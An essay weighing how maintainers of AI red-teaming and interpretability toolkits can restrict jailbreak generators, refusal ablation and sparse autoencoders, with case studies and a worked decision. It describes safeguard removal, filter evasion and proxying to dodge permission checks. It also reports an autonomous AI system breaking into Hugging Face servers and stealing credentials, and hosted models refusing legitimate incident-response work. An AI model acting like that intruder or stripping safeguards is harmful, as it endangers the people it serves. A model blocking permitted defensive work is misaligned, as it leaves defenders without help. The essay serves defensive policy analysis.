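Anyone can edit open-source code, so a downloadable toolkit can reliably limit its users only by leaving something out. The simplest option is to ship the harness without a jailbreak generator. Testers then have to write attacks themselves or connect a model to do so. A large company can manage this, but a small team may test with a few weak prompts and wrongly conclude that its product is safe. Users can also get around the omission by borrowing a generator from another toolkit or by instructing a general model to write attacks, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. Leaving out the judge as well would not help much. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of judge during an attack did not affect success when the attacker had many attempts.

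Leaving out automated jailbreak generation makes more sense when the generator is a trained model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that hostile users can't access the skills GPT-Red learned in training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release it. OpenAI can still use GPT-Red's attacks to train its own models, but other developers can't use the generator or check OpenAI's results with it.

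A maintainer can also ship only attacks that providers have already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt the traditional computer security rule that researchers wait a few months for a fix before publishing. Old attacks can check that a fix still works after an update, but they are a poor measure of general safety because a model can learn to resist the attacks it has seen and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

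It can be hard to tell whether an attack is "fixed", because a jailbreak that no longer works on one provider's model may still work on another's, or on older open-weight models. In FAR.AI's results, the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. Maintainers may also have nobody to ask whether an attack has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks bound participants to secrecy. Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that its participants may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. A maintainer could test each attack on the main hosted models before including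 it, and again at every release.

Harmless stand-in goals reduce a different risk, that a successful attack will produce dangerous text. Wallace and colleagues trained partly on tasks in which the target has to keep a PIN secret. The attack has worked if the PIN appears in the answer, so software can score it without a judge. These tests are less realistic, because a filter for weapons questions will not react to a PIN, and a model that reliably refuses to help with a poison might still guard a PIN badly.

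An attack method that uses stand-in goals can still be dangerous, because a user can replace the goal with a harmful one by editing a line of text. The agents in *Claudini* developed some of their methods by making small open-weight models produce random text, and those methods later worked for prompt injection against a much larger model with special defences. A maintainer should therefore treat stand-in goals as a way to keep dangerous answers out of test results, and decide separately whether the generator is safe to publish.

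A maintainer without a server can still release a useful toolkit containing the harness, its records, a library of attacks that no longer work on the main hosted models, and stand-in test goals. Users could connect their own attacking model, but the toolkit would not include one trained to attack. A team with access to a good general model loses fairly little from that omission, and the toolkit gives an attacker little beyond what such a model already provides.

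### Restrictions that need a server

Some restrictions work only if part of the toolkit runs on a computer that the user does not control. For example, before a test begins, the service could require the user to prove control of the target system by placing a code on it, or to show permission from its owner. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a service for business customers, with terms that allow them to submit only what they own or have express permission to test. It refers people who want open-source tools to Promptfoo.

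A technical check is hard to design because many products are built on someone else's model. An attacker could set up a simple website that passes every message to a hosted model, prove control of the website, and test the model through it. To stop this, the service would also have to ask for the model provider's permission. That requirement would stop many independent researchers too, because probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies and legal protection for good-faith testers is uncertain, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. A provider could then prevent criticism of its model by never giving permission. The check would be fairer if providers offered standing permission to researchers who follow published rules.

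A service can also return aggregate scores and withhold the target model's answers. Scores may be enough for a buyer who wants to compare models, and FAR.AI published its costs and rankings while holding some attacks back. But without the answers, a developer can't easily repair a failure, and outsiders can't tell whether the judge was right. When Wallace and colleagues inspected the only recorded success against GPT-5.6 in one test, they found that it was a grading mistake. The service could give the full record to the target model's developer and only the scores to everyone else. Withholding answers is almost useless in a local toolkit, because they pass through the user's own machine and the user can save them.

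A hosted generator with logs allows more than either of these, since testers can see their results and the host can look for misuse. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Promptfoo's servers receive a description of the user's application when generating attacks, and the target's answers when grading the results. A hospital or a bank may be unable to share either. Promptfoo sells such customers a version that runs entirely on their own network, which restores their privacy but leaves Promptfoo without logs of how they use it. A host that stores successful attacks also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

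Users can get past weak identity checks with a disposable email address, or copy the attacks the service generates and send them to another target. Logs discourage such misuse only if the host reads them and can connect an account to a person. A contest is a more limited kind of hosted service, because the organiser chooses the targets and obtains the developers' consent. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's new arena offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks of leading companies' models. The arena gives skilled people a legitimate place to attack those models, but a company that needs to test its own product before launch must still find a tool elsewhere.

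## What defenders and researchers lose when a function is left out

In July 2025 FAR.AI published a toolkit that removes an open-weight model's safeguards, then tests what the model will do without them. Many maintainers would leave out the function that removes safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that testing a model only while it still refuses is a poor guide to the danger of releasing its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can change it.

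There was little sign that leading developers tested their models with safeguards removed. Meta generally published no figures for its models' dangerous capabilities, Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 apparently covered only the model with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. A public toolkit lets outsiders run the test when a developer won't.

### What FAR.AI measured

The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. Ideally, testers would ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one would mean publishing the expert's answers. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

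effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves but test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The software picks whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that was about to refuse. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. FAR.AI wrote 1,111 of these requests with the help of another model, and 283 of them are about biological weapons.

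The main case study used five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The next table applies those two compliance rates to every model to show how much accuracy alone contributes.

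| Model | Accuracy | Score at 5% compliance | Score at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that only guesses | 25% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Smallest Llama 3 | About 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Largest Llama 3 | About 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |

The real results followed the same pattern. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, but with their safeguards removed, larger models scored higher. The Qwen 2.5 family behaved similarly. Someone who tested only the released versions would have thought the largest model about as dangerous as the smallest. The main exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which complied far more often than the others even with its safeguards on.

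The score is a rough proxy, and its absolute values mean little because a model that knows nothing can still get 0.24. Correcting for lucky guesses would make the trend steeper, because the share of questions the models knew would rise from about 40% to 80%. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that the score overstates the danger if models are less accurate on harmful requests than on the harmless questions.

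### Which results needed the removal function

An ordinary testing toolkit could have found the rise in accuracy, because the original models scored as well on the multiple-choice questions as those with refusals removed. But FAR.AI needed the removal function to show that refusals were easy to remove from models of different sizes and that the models still worked afterwards. Removing safeguards by further training usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while refusal ablation hardly changed it.

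The toolkit also tests for accidental weakening of safeguards. A company may accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it further on harmless data. It can catch this just by measuring compliance before and after its own training, which doesn't require a function for removing safeguards.

Other maintainers can examine their own functions in the same way, by listing the studies and audits that used a function and asking which results would have been impossible without it. If most of those results needed only the measurements, defenders and researchers would lose less without the removal step than they might expect from the full list.

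### Whether a gated release would have done as well

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for building the toolkit: to show how fragile safeguards are, to track the safety gap as models grow, to put the attacks and tests in one package, and to encourage stronger safeguards. A gated release could have served the first two fairly well. FAR.AI could have published its results and given the code only to a few other laboratories to check them, but this small group would then have had to test every important new model itself.

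Encouraging stronger safeguards depends more on openness. Dombrowski and colleagues compare their toolkit with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020 that alter images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Because everyone can run the same attacks, researchers can compare defences fairly and find out when a defence seemed strong only because its inventors tested it weakly. Dombrowski and colleagues credit standard attacks with spurring research on robust image classifiers, and hope their toolkit will do the same for open-weight models.

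Muhamed and colleagues found that a defence can hold up against standard ablation and still fail once an automated tool searches for better settings. A strong public attack would expose such a defence early. Journal reviewers could also reasonably ask every author to run it, including a student with no contacts at a large laboratory. That request would be hard to justify if the student had to apply for access and might be turned down.

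However, the comparison with images supports only the claim that a standard attack is useful. A fooled image classifier in a university laboratory is of little use to a criminal, but a successful attack on a language model's safeguards can leave behind a working model that no longer refuses harmful requests. A hosted test could avoid this by having researchers upload a defended model to a server, which would attack it, return the compliance rate and delete the altered copy. But researchers couldn't easily adapt the attack to their own defence, and defences tuned to one fixed attack might score well without being much stronger.

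Voss (2026) reports in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* that Muhamed and colleagues tested their defence against Heretic, the free tool the FT used to strip Llama 3.3 of its safeguards. This supports FAR.AI's argument that public attacks help people build defences. Because Heretic is already available, researchers would still have a strong attack if the next toolkit omitted one.

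FAR.AI released the 1,111 harmful requests without answers because the answers could be dangerous, and suggested that researchers with more sensitive questions keep them private and use the toolkit to analyse them. But the toolkit also includes 51 harmful requests with full answers, which users need to train away a model's safeguards. The case for releasing these openly is weaker than the case for releasing the code, because they give novices data they would otherwise have to find or write. FAR.AI could have given them only to vetted laboratories and published everything else.

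Gating the ablation code would have protected less. Arditi and colleagues had already published code for the method, and FAR.AI's version still requires some programming to add a new kind of model. In this case, it would probably have been best to release the code and tests openly and gate the training data.

### "Already being exploited"

Miehling and colleagues accept that someone could steer a model into helping with a harmful request, but they defend IBM's steering toolkit partly on the grounds that "these mechanisms are already being exploited in the wild."

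That is true, but it doesn't settle how much harm another tool would add. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. A maintainer could have said in 2024 that people were already exploiting ablation, and the number of models still grew about tenfold. New tools that made ablation much easier probably caused part of that growth. The figures count models rather than harmful uses, but they show how quickly an existing practice can spread once it requires less skill.

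The claim is more convincing for IBM's own toolkit than for a one-click tool, because IBM's users have to supply examples of the behaviour they want to change and choose how strongly to change it. Miehling and colleagues also make a better argument, that people need such tools to discover the side effects of steering. In one experiment, as they increased the weight that a small Qwen model gave to its instructions, the quality of its answers fell, and beyond a certain point the model also became worse at following the instructions. A company that steers its models needs to find that point before its customers do, and without a public toolkit each company would have to build its own software to look for it.

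### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The system accessed some internal datasets and took credentials.

The responders wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, but the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and none of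 the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

A safeguard that checks only the text of a request can't reliably distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, because both may submit the same code. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't solve this, since attackers can lie, and lying worked fairly often in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. Content restrictions in a toolkit have the same weakness. If a jailbreak generator rejects every request that mentions a weapon, a tester can't use it to find out whether a chatbot would help someone build one.

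Identity checks can separate these users better, but they take time, and a company in the middle of an intrusion can't wait for someone to approve an application. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and vet it before they need it. Toolkit maintainers who restrict a function could likewise approve incident responders and auditors in advance.

The incident is weaker evidence for one-click ablation. Hugging Face describes using GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention removing its safeguards. CAISI had found those safeguards loose enough to allow help with cyberattacks. The responders found a capable model that would do the work, and they didn't have to alter it. Ablation would matter more to defenders if future open-weight models refused such work as often as hosted models do. Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures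 on hosted models."

Hugging Face didn't know at first which model was behind the intrusion. According to Fortune, OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released. The intrusion is therefore not a known case of someone misusing a stripped open-weight model.

### What auditors need

Auditors need some of these functions for routine work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious problems. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or alter the activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger with text. They can also train the model further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove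 come back. They can test a model separately from its filters, which matters because an outsider who sees a blocked request often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked it.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what a probe can add. An auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users. Black-box access lets the auditor look for examples, but finding none proves little. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics with which to adjust its answers. An auditor can try only some classifiers, so failing to find the information is at best strong evidence that the model lacks it. Good public probes and tools for training them make this evidence easier to collect.

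*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum for an informative audit may be too little for a thorough one.

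Neither argument requires every auditing tool to be public. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one, or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. A maintainer could give contracted auditors a restricted function under similar terms.

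Someone has to invent and test auditing methods before an auditor can use them under contract. Much of this work happens on open-weight models, where anyone with the right tools can contribute. A maintainer who restricts refusal ablation can still support this work by keeping general-purpose ablation and probe training public.

### Who bears the cost of gating

The loss falls mostly on people who are hard for an access programme to assess. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) draw on their own and their colleagues' experience of testing hosted models. They report that researchers without connections at an AI company sometimes applied for access and heard nothing, and they describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved the chances of getting into its programmes. These observations come from informal discussions, so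 they can't show how common such problems were. One cause may have been that companies assigned too few people to read the applications, and a volunteer-run toolkit could easily have the same problem.

Students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and a three-month delay can take up most of a student project. People outside rich countries may have similar difficulties if reviewers mainly recognise American and European universities. Excluding them would also leave weaknesses undiscovered. Longpre and colleagues report that outside testers have found failures in languages with little training data. Someone who speaks such a language may be well placed to find these failures but know nobody at the company that built the model.

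A company that makes both a toolkit and the models under test has an obvious conflict of interest when it decides who gets the toolkit's strongest functions. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Fear of suspension can lead researchers to study less sensitive failures or share their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise researchers, or offer a transparent appeal when they suspend an account. Either approach would also suit a toolkit with restricted functions.

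Longpre and colleagues also ask companies for two safe harbours. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The US Department of Justice had already said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition concerns security flaws. Longpre and colleagues also want to protect research on other unwanted behaviour, such as harmful or biased answers.

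Progress since then has been limited, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave still found legal protection uncertain in August 2026. Anthropic's newer jailbreak programme lets participants publish, but it does little for people who test a model without joining. If a toolkit also restricts its jailbreak generator to approved users, outsiders may lose access to the tool and still lack legal protection.

A maintainer can measure some of these losses for a gated function by recording how long applications take, how many fail and where the applicants live. Those figures would leave out people who never apply, though some of them might report abandoned projects through a short public form.

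### What the tools' authors think

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, thinks people should have tools like it. In Stokel-Walker's article for the AI news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), he calls safety training "censorship" and argues that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Many people do have harmless reasons to want a model that never refuses, but "answering machine" poorly describes a model like GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks on its own.

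Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. He is more concerned about sites that offer everyone models with the safeguards already removed. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against the attacks he has in mind.

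Woodward objects to distributing finished models, so the objection applies much less to a toolkit that ablates a model for a test and then discards it. Such a toolkit would serve researchers but not the users Weidmann wants to help, who need a model they can keep.

Andrew Arditi helped discover the method that Heretic automates, and in 2024 he and his co-authors thought publishing it added little risk. He said "I honestly feel a bit torn" when asked in November 2026 about the stripped models that people now share.

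## Choosing between omission, reduced versions, gated access, delay and licence terms

A maintainer who decides not to release a function without restrictions has six main options. From most to least restrictive, they are omitting the function, shipping a reduced version, running it only as a monitored service, giving it only to vetted users, delaying its release, and publishing it under a licence that forbids misuse. A more restrictive option isn't always more effective. If an attacker can rebuild the function in a week, omitting it prevents little more misuse than a licence would, and hinders researchers much more.

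| Restriction | Whom it stops | Cost to run | Usual way round it | Can the maintainer change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | Most novices and many independent researchers; only delays skilled attackers | None | Rebuild it from the published method | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Reduced version | Novices who need the missing part; few researchers, if the rest meets their needs | Some design work | Add the missing part back | Can add more later, but not take anything back |
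| Monitored service | Most novices, some skilled attackers, and defenders with confidential data | Servers, and people to read the logs | Use several accounts, or copy the output | Yes, except for output that users have saved |
| Vetted access | Nearly all novices, many skilled attackers, and researchers without credentials | Reviewing applications | Lie, steal an account or leak a copy | Yes on a server, no once users have a copy |
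| Delay | Everyone, for a time | Working with defenders before release | Wait, or get it from another publisher | Only before release |
| Licence terms | Companies and researchers who follow rules; almost no attackers | Little, unless the maintainer enforces them | Ignore them | Only for later versions |

These entries assume that no equally easy substitute exists. If one does, none of the six will stop many attackers.

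### Omission and reduced versions

Omission takes no work from the maintainer and leaves the other options open, but users who need the function have to build it themselves. If 50 laboratories each spend a week rebuilding it, the field loses about a year of one person's work. Some of them may publish what they built, perhaps with less care than the maintainer would have taken. A maintainer who omits a function should watch for add-ons that restore it, because a popular add-on can make the omission pointless.

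A reduced version keeps the part that defenders need. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes a hosted model that gives users certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. In its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic allows other companies to build similar "constrained products" on its models. Customers of these products can't direct the model or see its raw output.

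Both arrangements work because the software runs on a computer the user doesn't control. With a downloadable toolkit, someone could post a few lines of code on a forum that let even novices restore the missing part. A reduced version is therefore most useful when the missing part takes a lot of work to rebuild, or when few people want it.

### Goodfire's Ember service

Goodfire combined several restrictions when it launched Ember, its hosted service for finding and steering features, in December 2024. Ember covered two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered both customers' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers could request the removed features by email.

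According to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in its autoencoder for the 8B model and 3.5% in its autoencoder for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, which practically never activate, so the share removed as harmful was lower, possibly much lower. The gap between the figures may also be a poor guide to how much harmful material each model had learned. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime, which the autoencoders had picked up from chat logs in their training data.

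Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that the company published the weights of both sparse autoencoders in January 2025, hoping to speed up research. According to the model card for the 70B version, Goodfire first removed the toxic features, which it offers to safety researchers on request. The card directs users to Ember for the feature labels.

McGrath and colleagues had argued a few weeks earlier that publishing autoencoders for the leading open models would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological misuse or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. They promised to keep tracking those risks. The argument was reasonable for Llama 3.3, but it holds only for weak models, so a maintainer couldn't use it now for an autoencoder trained on a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

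Removing features from an autoencoder changes nothing in the model that the autoencoder describes. An autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is one feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is on the current text, and b is a constant vector. Removing the second feature deletes d₂ from the list, but Llama's weights stay the same, so it still computes the same x, including the part along d₂. Anyone who runs Llama on text about the removed feature's subject can record the activations and train a new autoencoder on them, which will probably find a similar direction.

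Outsiders already train their own sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* presents one with 16,384 features, trained on about 50 million tokens of text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a larger model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker might not need to train anything, because another group released a set of autoencoders for that model in 2024, called Llama Scope. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar set for Alibaba's Qwen models, cites Llama Scope. Goodfire's removal would still have stopped a novice who wanted to search for a harmful concept by name, since a freshly trained autoencoder has no labels.

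Goodfire chose which features to remove by their subject, which left a more important control in place: the refusal feature it had turned up to resist jailbreaks. Customers could still use that feature, and could presumably turn it down. On the hosted service, the output filter would still have checked the result. If the published weights include the same feature, someone running them on a private machine has no such filter.

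Goodfire deprecated Ember's demo interface and API in February 2026, according to the write-up of *Why you should care about AI interpretability* (2025), a talk by Bissell, a member of its technical staff. The write-up doesn't give a reason. Goodfire now offers a platform called Silico on request, according to its *Build AI models the way you write software*, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per user per month. Goodfire could withdraw the service whenever it wanted, but it can't withdraw the weights that people have downloaded. Researchers who depend on a monitored service can therefore lose their tool when the host changes its business.

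### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most developed vetting schemes come from companies that restrict their own hosted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Most customers get Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme for security work and another for the life sciences.

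The cybersecurity programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business details for organisations, and a description of the work | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation or certified staff | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
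| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and an account of what the lower tier doesn't allow | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each one with the US government |

Several details of Anthropic's programme would suit a toolkit. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or a client reference. Organisations that apply for a higher tier can use a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic also keeps data from nearly everyone in the programme to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its discretion.

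OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a similar scheme. Approved users may not resell access or pass it on to customers, and they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Individual members have to show government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, from September 2026, they also have to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Such a passkey is much harder to steal than a password, so an attacker who couldn't pass the identity check would find it harder to take over the account of someone who passed it.

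For biology, OpenAI also relies on a contract. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation may use the programme only for the research in its approved application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If a breach leads to claims from third parties, the organisation generally has to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI can enforce these terms to some extent because it knows who its customers are and can cut off their access.

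Vetting also keeps out some people with good reasons to apply. The OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes an applicant who passed the ID check but was refused access. A support reply said the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. One complaint can't show how common this is, but OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route to its specialist biology model for academic labs at US universities. This helps people without a business contract, but not those in other countries.

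Suppose 1,000 people apply for a restricted function and 10 of them intend harm. A check that turns away 90% of the harmful applicants and 10% of the others would stop 9 harmful people and 99 legitimate ones. Reviewing all the applications would take 500 hours at half an hour each. This check may be worthwhile for a function that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, but it is hard to justify for one that makes spam slightly easier to write. Even a good check lets some harmful applicants through, and OpenAI says its own measures for organisations are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

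Anthropic and OpenAI let approved users send requests to a model on a server, but a toolkit maintainer may give users a file to download. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 5% with 5 recipients, 18% with 20 and 87% with 200. The maintainer can't undo a leak by closing an account. Vetted access to a downloadable function therefore suits only small groups, and a function that hundreds of people need should stay on a server or become public.

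### Delay

Delay stops everyone equally, so it helps only if defenders use the time well. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. Large firms got early access in April 2026, and roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also received the model (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more, it said that making such models widely available would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. It then released the Fable models with safeguards, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access to Mythos through the verification programme.

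Anthropic's delay depended on a condition. This has an advantage over a fixed date, which can arrive before defenders are ready. But if nobody can meet the condition, the delay becomes an omission without anyone deciding on it. A maintainer can avoid both problems by publishing the condition with a date for reconsidering it.

A toolkit maintainer who delays a release should also be able to name the defender who needs the time. A hosted model's provider can use the delay to fix a new jailbreak, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A research group that finds a stronger ablation method could still warn developers who are about to publish weights, so that they can test their defences against it before release.

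Delaying a release takes little effort, but it stops working as soon as anyone else publishes the same thing. Each organisation with early access could also leak it.

### Qwen-Scope and licence terms

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026 with hardly any practical restrictions. It published 14 sets of autoencoder weights for seven open-weight models, covering every layer of each. The terms prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", as well as producing or spreading harmful information. Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean. Qwen repeats this warning on the model cards, next to instructions for running the files.

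A downloaded file keeps working after its user loses authorisation. Many users may also never read the terms, because Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists the weights for one of the models in a form that loads directly into an interpretability library. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse.

The wording could also deter people whom Qwen wants to help, and is unlikely to deter criminals. In one of the team's examples, a model answering in English unexpectedly switches to Chinese, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature prevents the switch. A company that did this in a commercial product would be interfering with a model's capabilities for a purpose other than scientific research. Qwen presumably doesn't object, because it presents the autoencoders as development tools, but a cautious company lawyer might.

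Publishing complete autoencoders has benefits that Goodfire's approach gave up. The Qwen team used toxic features to build a detector of toxic text in several languages. Goodfire removed toxic features from its autoencoders, which would have made them much less useful for this. The Qwen team also looked for safety-related features that its training data rarely activated, then generated examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of these scored 77.75% on a safety test that penalised both harmful answers and needless refusals. Models trained only on ordinary examples scored 71.75% with 8,000 examples and 78.75% with 120,000. Small developers who can't collect 120,000 examples could benefit from this method if the autoencoder still contains the relevant features.

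A licence can still be useful, because honest users can learn from it what the maintainer considers acceptable, and it may support a complaint to a site that hosts a harmful product built with the toolkit. But the maintainer shouldn't expect less misuse because of it.

### A worked decision

This example and its numbers are invented. A university team of four maintains a free toolkit for open-weight models that fit on a single workstation. The next version could include refusal ablation that saves the altered model, three pretrained classifiers, and a jailbreak generator that uses an attacking model the team trained. The team has about 100 hours a year for administering restrictions.

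| Part of the toolkit | Estimated effect on misuse | Value to defenders | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click ablation | Between 0 and 180 more successful misusers per 1,000 | High for measurements, low for saved models | Reduced version that measures compliance and discards the model | A study that is impossible without saved copies |
| Judge that recognises refusals | Close to none | High | Publish | A new version that also grades how useful a harmful answer is |
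| Filter that a hosted chatbot relies on | An attacker needs about 5 accounts, down from 50 | Moderate, as open alternatives exist | Omit the weights, publish the training code | The chatbot's provider replaces the filter |
| Deception probe | Unknown | High for auditors, if developers can't train against it | Vetted access for 5 auditing groups | Someone publishes an equally good probe |
| Attack loop, records and old jailbreaks | Close to none | High | Publish | The old jailbreaks work on a major new model |
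| Trained attacking model | About 310 more successful misusers per 1,000 | High, as it finds failures that other tools miss | Monitored service for 10 vetted groups | General-purpose models become equally good attackers |

To estimate the effect of one-click ablation, the team asked novices to remove a harmless habit from a small model. Seventeen of the 60 people who used the best free tool succeeded, as did 18 of another 60 who used the new function. That suggests 17 more successes per 1,000 people, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anything from none to about 180. To estimate the difference to within 20 per 1,000, the team would need about 4,000 volunteers in each group.

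The team can't afford that, so it decides based on what users would lose. They can do their research with temporary ablation and a compliance rate, so they would lose little without the saved model, even if including it would have added no misusers. If a research group does need saved copies, the team can help that group without changing the public version.

The team found 1,000 reworded requests that passed its own copy of the filter, and the chatbot's provider ran them through the live filter, where 12 got through. Without the copy, only about 1 in 1,000 would have. An attacker who can make 20 attempts before losing an account would therefore have about a 21% chance of success per account, compared with 2% without the copy. Small developers lose a convenient filter, but they can use one of the open-weight classifiers that no large service depends on. The team also keeps the training data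 private so that others can't make a close copy.

The team has no estimate for the deception probe because nobody knows how likely a developer is to train a model to get past it. If one did, the probe would lose most of its value to auditors, and the team could not restore that value. With five recipients, a leak is fairly unlikely in any one year.

The team tested the trained attacker against a consenting provider's model. A single attempt succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 2% when a general-purpose model wrote the attempt and 1% when it came from a fixed list of old jailbreaks. Over 20 attempts, these rates give a 64%, 33% and 18% chance of at least one success. Attackers can already use a general-purpose model, so releasing the trained attacker would help about 310 more people in 1,000 succeed within 20 attempts. Comparing it with the old list would give 460, which overstates the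 effect of the release.

The team therefore keeps the trained attacker on its own server, where approved groups can use it only against systems whose owners have agreed. Vetting the 10 groups, along with the 5 that receive the deception probe, takes about 30 hours, and reading the logs takes an hour a week. That comes to 82 hours in the first year, within the team's limit. If the team no longer has time to read the logs, it will close the service. The team reports new jailbreaks that the attacker finds to the affected provider first, and adds them to the public collection once they no longer work on the main hosted models.

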